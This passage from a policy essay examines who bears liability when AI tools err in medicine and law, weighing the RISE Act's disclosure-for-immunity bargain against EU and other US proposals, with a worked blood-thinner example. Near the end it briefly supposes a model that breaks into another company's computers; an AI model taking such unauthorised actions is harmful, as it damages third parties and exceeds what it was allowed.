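Once ONC's change takes effect, a hospital can still demand the same information in its contract, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital chain may well get it, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and probably fewer staff who would know what to ask for.

A hospital that has the figures is also easier to blame. If its safety team did nothing after learning that an alert caught only 70% of sepsis cases, a patient's lawyer could use that against the hospital. Blaming the hospital seems fairer than blaming a doctor who had seen one or two misses, because the hospital could have replaced the alert. It also follows the reasoning in *Taylor*, the surgical robot case. The RISE Act would give the developer immunity in return for disclosure, but none of the three regimes does.

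Organisations could also record how often human review changes the result. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, is testing AI in six states to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the share approved rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians must therefore have approved at least 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. They were not simply accepting the AI's answer, though they may not have been right each time. The figures became public only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, sued for government records. A hospital that kept similar records, and checked a sample of the changed decisions against what later happened to the patients, would have some of the evidence Green asks for.

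## The RISE Act proposal to exempt developers who disclose

Unlike these three regimes, the RISE Act would protect developers from lawsuits in return for publishing how well their tools perform. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the bill, S. 2081, on 12 June 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025) would make developers immune from civil liability for a product's errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. The professional would remain answerable to the client. Lummis's office argued in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that professionals should keep their duty to verify a system's outputs, and that developers should publish enough for professionals to decide which systems to use.

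The bill has made no visible progress. PolicySoup's tracking page, *RISE Act of 2025*, lists it as still before the Senate Commerce Committee, and AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* shows no cosponsors and no action since its introduction. It was meant to take effect on 1 December 2025, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. FastDemocracy's *RISE Act* page covers a different bill, S. 3589, which passed the Senate on 9 November 2026. At the state level, Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would similarly limit developers' liability for "critical harms" that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they publish a safety protocol and a transparency report.

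### What a developer would have to publish

To qualify for immunity, a developer must publish a model card and a model specification before deploying the product, and keep both up to date. The model card must include performance metrics and describe safeguards against errors. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including any hidden system prompt and the guidance for people who rated its outputs during training. The developer may redact trade secrets unrelated to safety, but must justify each redaction in writing. It must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations, failure modes and suitable uses.

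These requirements could produce useful warnings. A supplier that knew its tool often missed tumours in dense breast tissue would have to tell radiologists. But "performance metrics" could mean almost any of the figures in the first section, including the 95% accuracy figure, which is a poor guide to how many cancers the tool misses. Under the bill, a model card would be judged by industry standards and by the rigour of competitors' cards, so a supplier with weak testing might qualify if its competitors' testing were equally weak.

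The bill does not require evidence that professionals can detect the product's errors. A supplier of mammogram software would have to describe how well the software works, but it could qualify for immunity without testing how often radiologists notice the software's wrong suggestions. That immunity would nonetheless depend on the radiologist being a competent check on the software.

### How a developer could lose immunity

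The bill protects developers from liability for ordinary negligence, but not for recklessness or wilful misconduct. A patient could still sue under state law for fraud, knowing misrepresentation or conduct outside a professional's use of the product. Otherwise the bill overrides state law, which governs most claims about defective products and malpractice. PYMNTS distinguishes this from a 2025 proposal to bar states from regulating AI, because the override concerns liability and not how developers design their systems. The bill still goes much further than the learned intermediary doctrine, which leaves a drug maker open to claims of defective design.

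The bill defines "error" broadly, which favors developers. The definition covers harmful outputs that a reasonable developer could have foreseen, as well as any failure at a task the product "expressly or implicitly represents itself as capable of performing". If a vendor promised lawyers "hallucination-free" citations and its tool invented a case, the client could not sue the vendor just because the promise was false. The client would have to show that the vendor knew it was false, acted recklessly or failed to meet the disclosure conditions.

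A developer must update its documents within 30 days of deploying a new version or discovering a new and material failure mode. Under the bill's text, a developer who misses the deadline loses immunity only if the failure to update "proximately causes" a harm that occurs after the deadline. VentureBeat (2025) omitted this condition and reported that missing the deadline ends immunity.

Suppose a supplier discovers on 1 March that its software misses a certain kind of brain bleed. The supplier has until 31 March to update the documents. If the software misses one of these bleeds on 20 March, the patient can't use the outdated documents to defeat the supplier's immunity, although she could argue that the supplier was reckless to wait. If the software misses one on 10 April with the documents still out of date, the patient must also show that the update would have prevented her injury. The supplier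 could reply that her radiologist never opened the model card. Pfizer won *Motus* on similar reasoning, because the doctor had not read its warnings.

### Does the professional have to exercise judgment?

The bill defines a learned professional as someone who has specialised training, a licence and duties to clients, and who "exercises independent professional judgment when using tools", including AI. The experiments with radiologists and other doctors put this assumption of independent judgment in doubt, since many participants followed wrong suggestions that they had the training to reject.

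The RISE Act could be read to mean that a doctor who simply accepts the AI's answer is not a learned professional on that occasion, so the developer has no immunity. This reading would give developers a reason to build tools that help doctors think for themselves, but it would also lead to some strange trials. The patient's lawyer would try to keep the developer in the case by showing that the doctor had deferred completely, while the developer would argue that the doctor had exercised independent judgment. A doctor who wanted the developer to share the cost would have to admit to having done little checking.

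On the other reading, the phrase describes what members of a profession generally do, as the requirements about licences and duties beside it do. The doctor would then count as a learned professional even after accepting an output without checking it, and the developer would stay immune. This reading seems closer to Lummis's purpose, because she wants professionals who fail to verify an output to be held responsible. But it makes the reference to independent judgment almost meaningless, since the developer would be immune whether or not anyone had exercised that judgment.

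Even under the first reading, a court would struggle to decide whether a doctor's judgment had been independent. If a radiologist looks less carefully because the AI has marked nothing, the radiologist has not blindly deferred to it, but the AI has still weakened the check that the bill relies on.

The definition of "client" also limits the bill's reach. A client is someone who engages a professional's services and relies on the professional's advice. A criminal defendant doesn't engage a judge's services or rely on a judge's advice, so the bill would probably not protect the maker of a risk score like COMPAS from a defendant's lawsuit.

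### Is the exchange worth making?

The case for the bill assumes that professionals can judge whether a tool is fit for their work, that they control the final decision, that they carry insurance, and that immunity leads developers to disclose what they otherwise would not.

Professionals have knowledge that developers lack. A doctor who learns that a tool was tested only on adults can decide not to use it on a child, and a lawyer can refuse a research tool whose developer discloses that it misdescribes cases. But deciding whether a tool is generally suitable is different from noticing that its latest answer is wrong. In many hospitals, doctors also don't choose the tools they use.

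A doctor can reject the AI's advice, and somebody should answer for the decision. A lawyer who files an invented citation without looking it up has little excuse. But Hamid Ekbia of Syracuse University has objected that the bill leaves the burden of risk on professionals and requires little of developers beyond transparency. Professionals can control a decision without controlling the system that influenced it. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that works on risks from AI, would treat developers of frontier models as manufacturers because they can test and safeguard those models. A developer who fixes a fault in a tool protects the patients of every doctor who uses it, not just those of one doctor who has become better at spotting its mistakes.

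The insurance premise is weaker. Malpractice insurance can compensate a patient whose doctor was negligent, even if the doctor couldn't afford to. But it ordinarily pays nothing if the doctor wasn't negligent, which is probably the case if the doctor couldn't have detected the AI's error. The bill also doesn't require professionals to have insurance, or explain why they should buy it for mistakes that developers could insure against too.

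Supporters' best argument is that the bill would increase transparency. A developer that publishes a weakness gives patients' lawyers evidence that it knew about the danger, so fear of lawsuits may discourage disclosure. Immunity would remove much of that fear. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that advised Lummis's office on the bill, tentatively endorsed it, according to VentureBeat. But its policy lead, Daniel Kokotajlo, warned that a company could keep its specifications secret by accepting liability, that 30 days might be too long to wait in a crisis, and that companies might redact too much.

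Congress could instead require disclosure without granting immunity, as the AI Act does in Europe. Such rules can be repealed, as HTI-1 shows, and a bargain that developers like might last longer. But in exchange for disclosure, the RISE Act would remove one reason for developers to fix the faults they disclose. Suppose a known fault injures 20 patients a year, each injury costs $200,000, and retraining the model would cost $1 million. If courts made the developer pay half of the $4 million in harm, retraining would cost less than leaving the fault alone. An immune developer would save nothing in damages by retraining. It might still retrain to keep its customers, but only if they read about the fault and had a better product to buy.

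A related weakness is that developers must document only *known* failure modes, so a developer that tests less has fewer to disclose. If its testing is no worse than its competitors', it may qualify for immunity with a shorter list of faults than a more careful developer would have to publish.

A narrower bill could grant immunity only for the kinds of error that professionals reliably catch in realistic tests. Invented citations might qualify, because a lawyer can detect them with a database search. A mistaken risk score computed from hundreds of variables probably would not.

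### One patient before and after the bill

Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to prescribe a blood thinner to a woman with an irregular heartbeat. An AI tool estimates her risk of serious bleeding from hundreds of items in her medical record and rates it low. The developer correctly reports in the tool's model card that 2% of its low-risk ratings are wrong. The developer has also listed every failure mode it knows about, but it never tested the tool on patients with her unusual combination of blood results. A simple test would have shown that the tool underestimates their risk. The doctor reviews the record carefully, finds nothing to contradict the rating and prescribes the drug, and the woman has a severe brain bleed.

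| Whom she might sue | Without the RISE Act | With the RISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor | She must prove negligence, which is difficult because a careful doctor could not have found the error | The same |
| The hospital | She must prove that it chose or monitored the tool carelessly, or that it is responsible for an employee's negligence | The same |
| The developer | She can allege negligent testing or a defective design, though courts have not settled whether such software is a product | She has no claim unless she can prove recklessness or another exception |

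She might lose against the developer today, but she could argue that it should have run the missing test. Under the RISE Act, that argument would fail even if she proved it, because failing to run a test is usually negligence, not recklessness. The 30-day duty would not help her either, because the developer had not discovered the fault. She could be left without compensation even though the developer had been careless.

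Now suppose the doctor was also careless and overlooked a clear warning of bleeding in the record. A jury awards $1 million and thinks the developer is 60% at fault and the doctor 40%. Without the bill, the developer might pay $600,000 and the doctor $400,000. With it, the result would depend on how the state divides fault when one party is immune. The patient could lose $600,000 if the jury may still assign 60% of the fault to the developer. Otherwise, the doctor could owe the full $1 million and be unable to recover any of it from the developer.

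Hospitals could also find it harder to protect themselves by contract. The bill's immunity covers civil liability in general and makes no express exception for broken contracts. If a supplier guaranteed a sensitivity of 90% and its tool fell far short, the supplier might argue that the hospital's claim was also about an "error" and was therefore barred by the bill.

### Laws that leave developers liable

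The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), moves in the opposite direction. It treats software as a product and its developer as a manufacturer. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. A warning cannot by itself make a defective product safe, and a doctor's contribution to the injury does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. The woman in the example could therefore sue the developer even if its model card was complete. She might still lose, because a tool that is wrong about 2% of low-risk patients may be as safe as the public is entitled to expect.

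The directive's new rules cover products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026 onwards. The original text excluded products that arrived on that day, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the cutoff to 8 December. The EU has also withdrawn its separate proposal for an AI Liability Directive. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports renewed calls for legislation to fill the gaps, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies contribute to one system.

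Some members of Congress also want to make developers easier to sue. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to do so, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The proposed AI LEAD Act would let individuals sue developers under federal law and would stop developers from using contracts to limit their liability unreasonably, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. That could help hospitals whose licence terms make them pay for a supplier's mistakes.

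The SAFE AI Act would go further than the RISE Act in regulating the most advanced models. Two Democrats and a Republican in the House announced its outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and a discussion draft followed. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also let states adopt stronger protections, whereas the RISE Act would override them.

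The SAFE AI Act's liability provision may not help the woman with the brain bleed, however. It seems better suited to a model that breaks into another company's computers than to one that gives a doctor a wrong risk score. A court might decide that the score isn't an "action", or that a patient isn't a third party when her own doctor used the model. The bill is also about frontier models, and a specialised medical tool may not be one.
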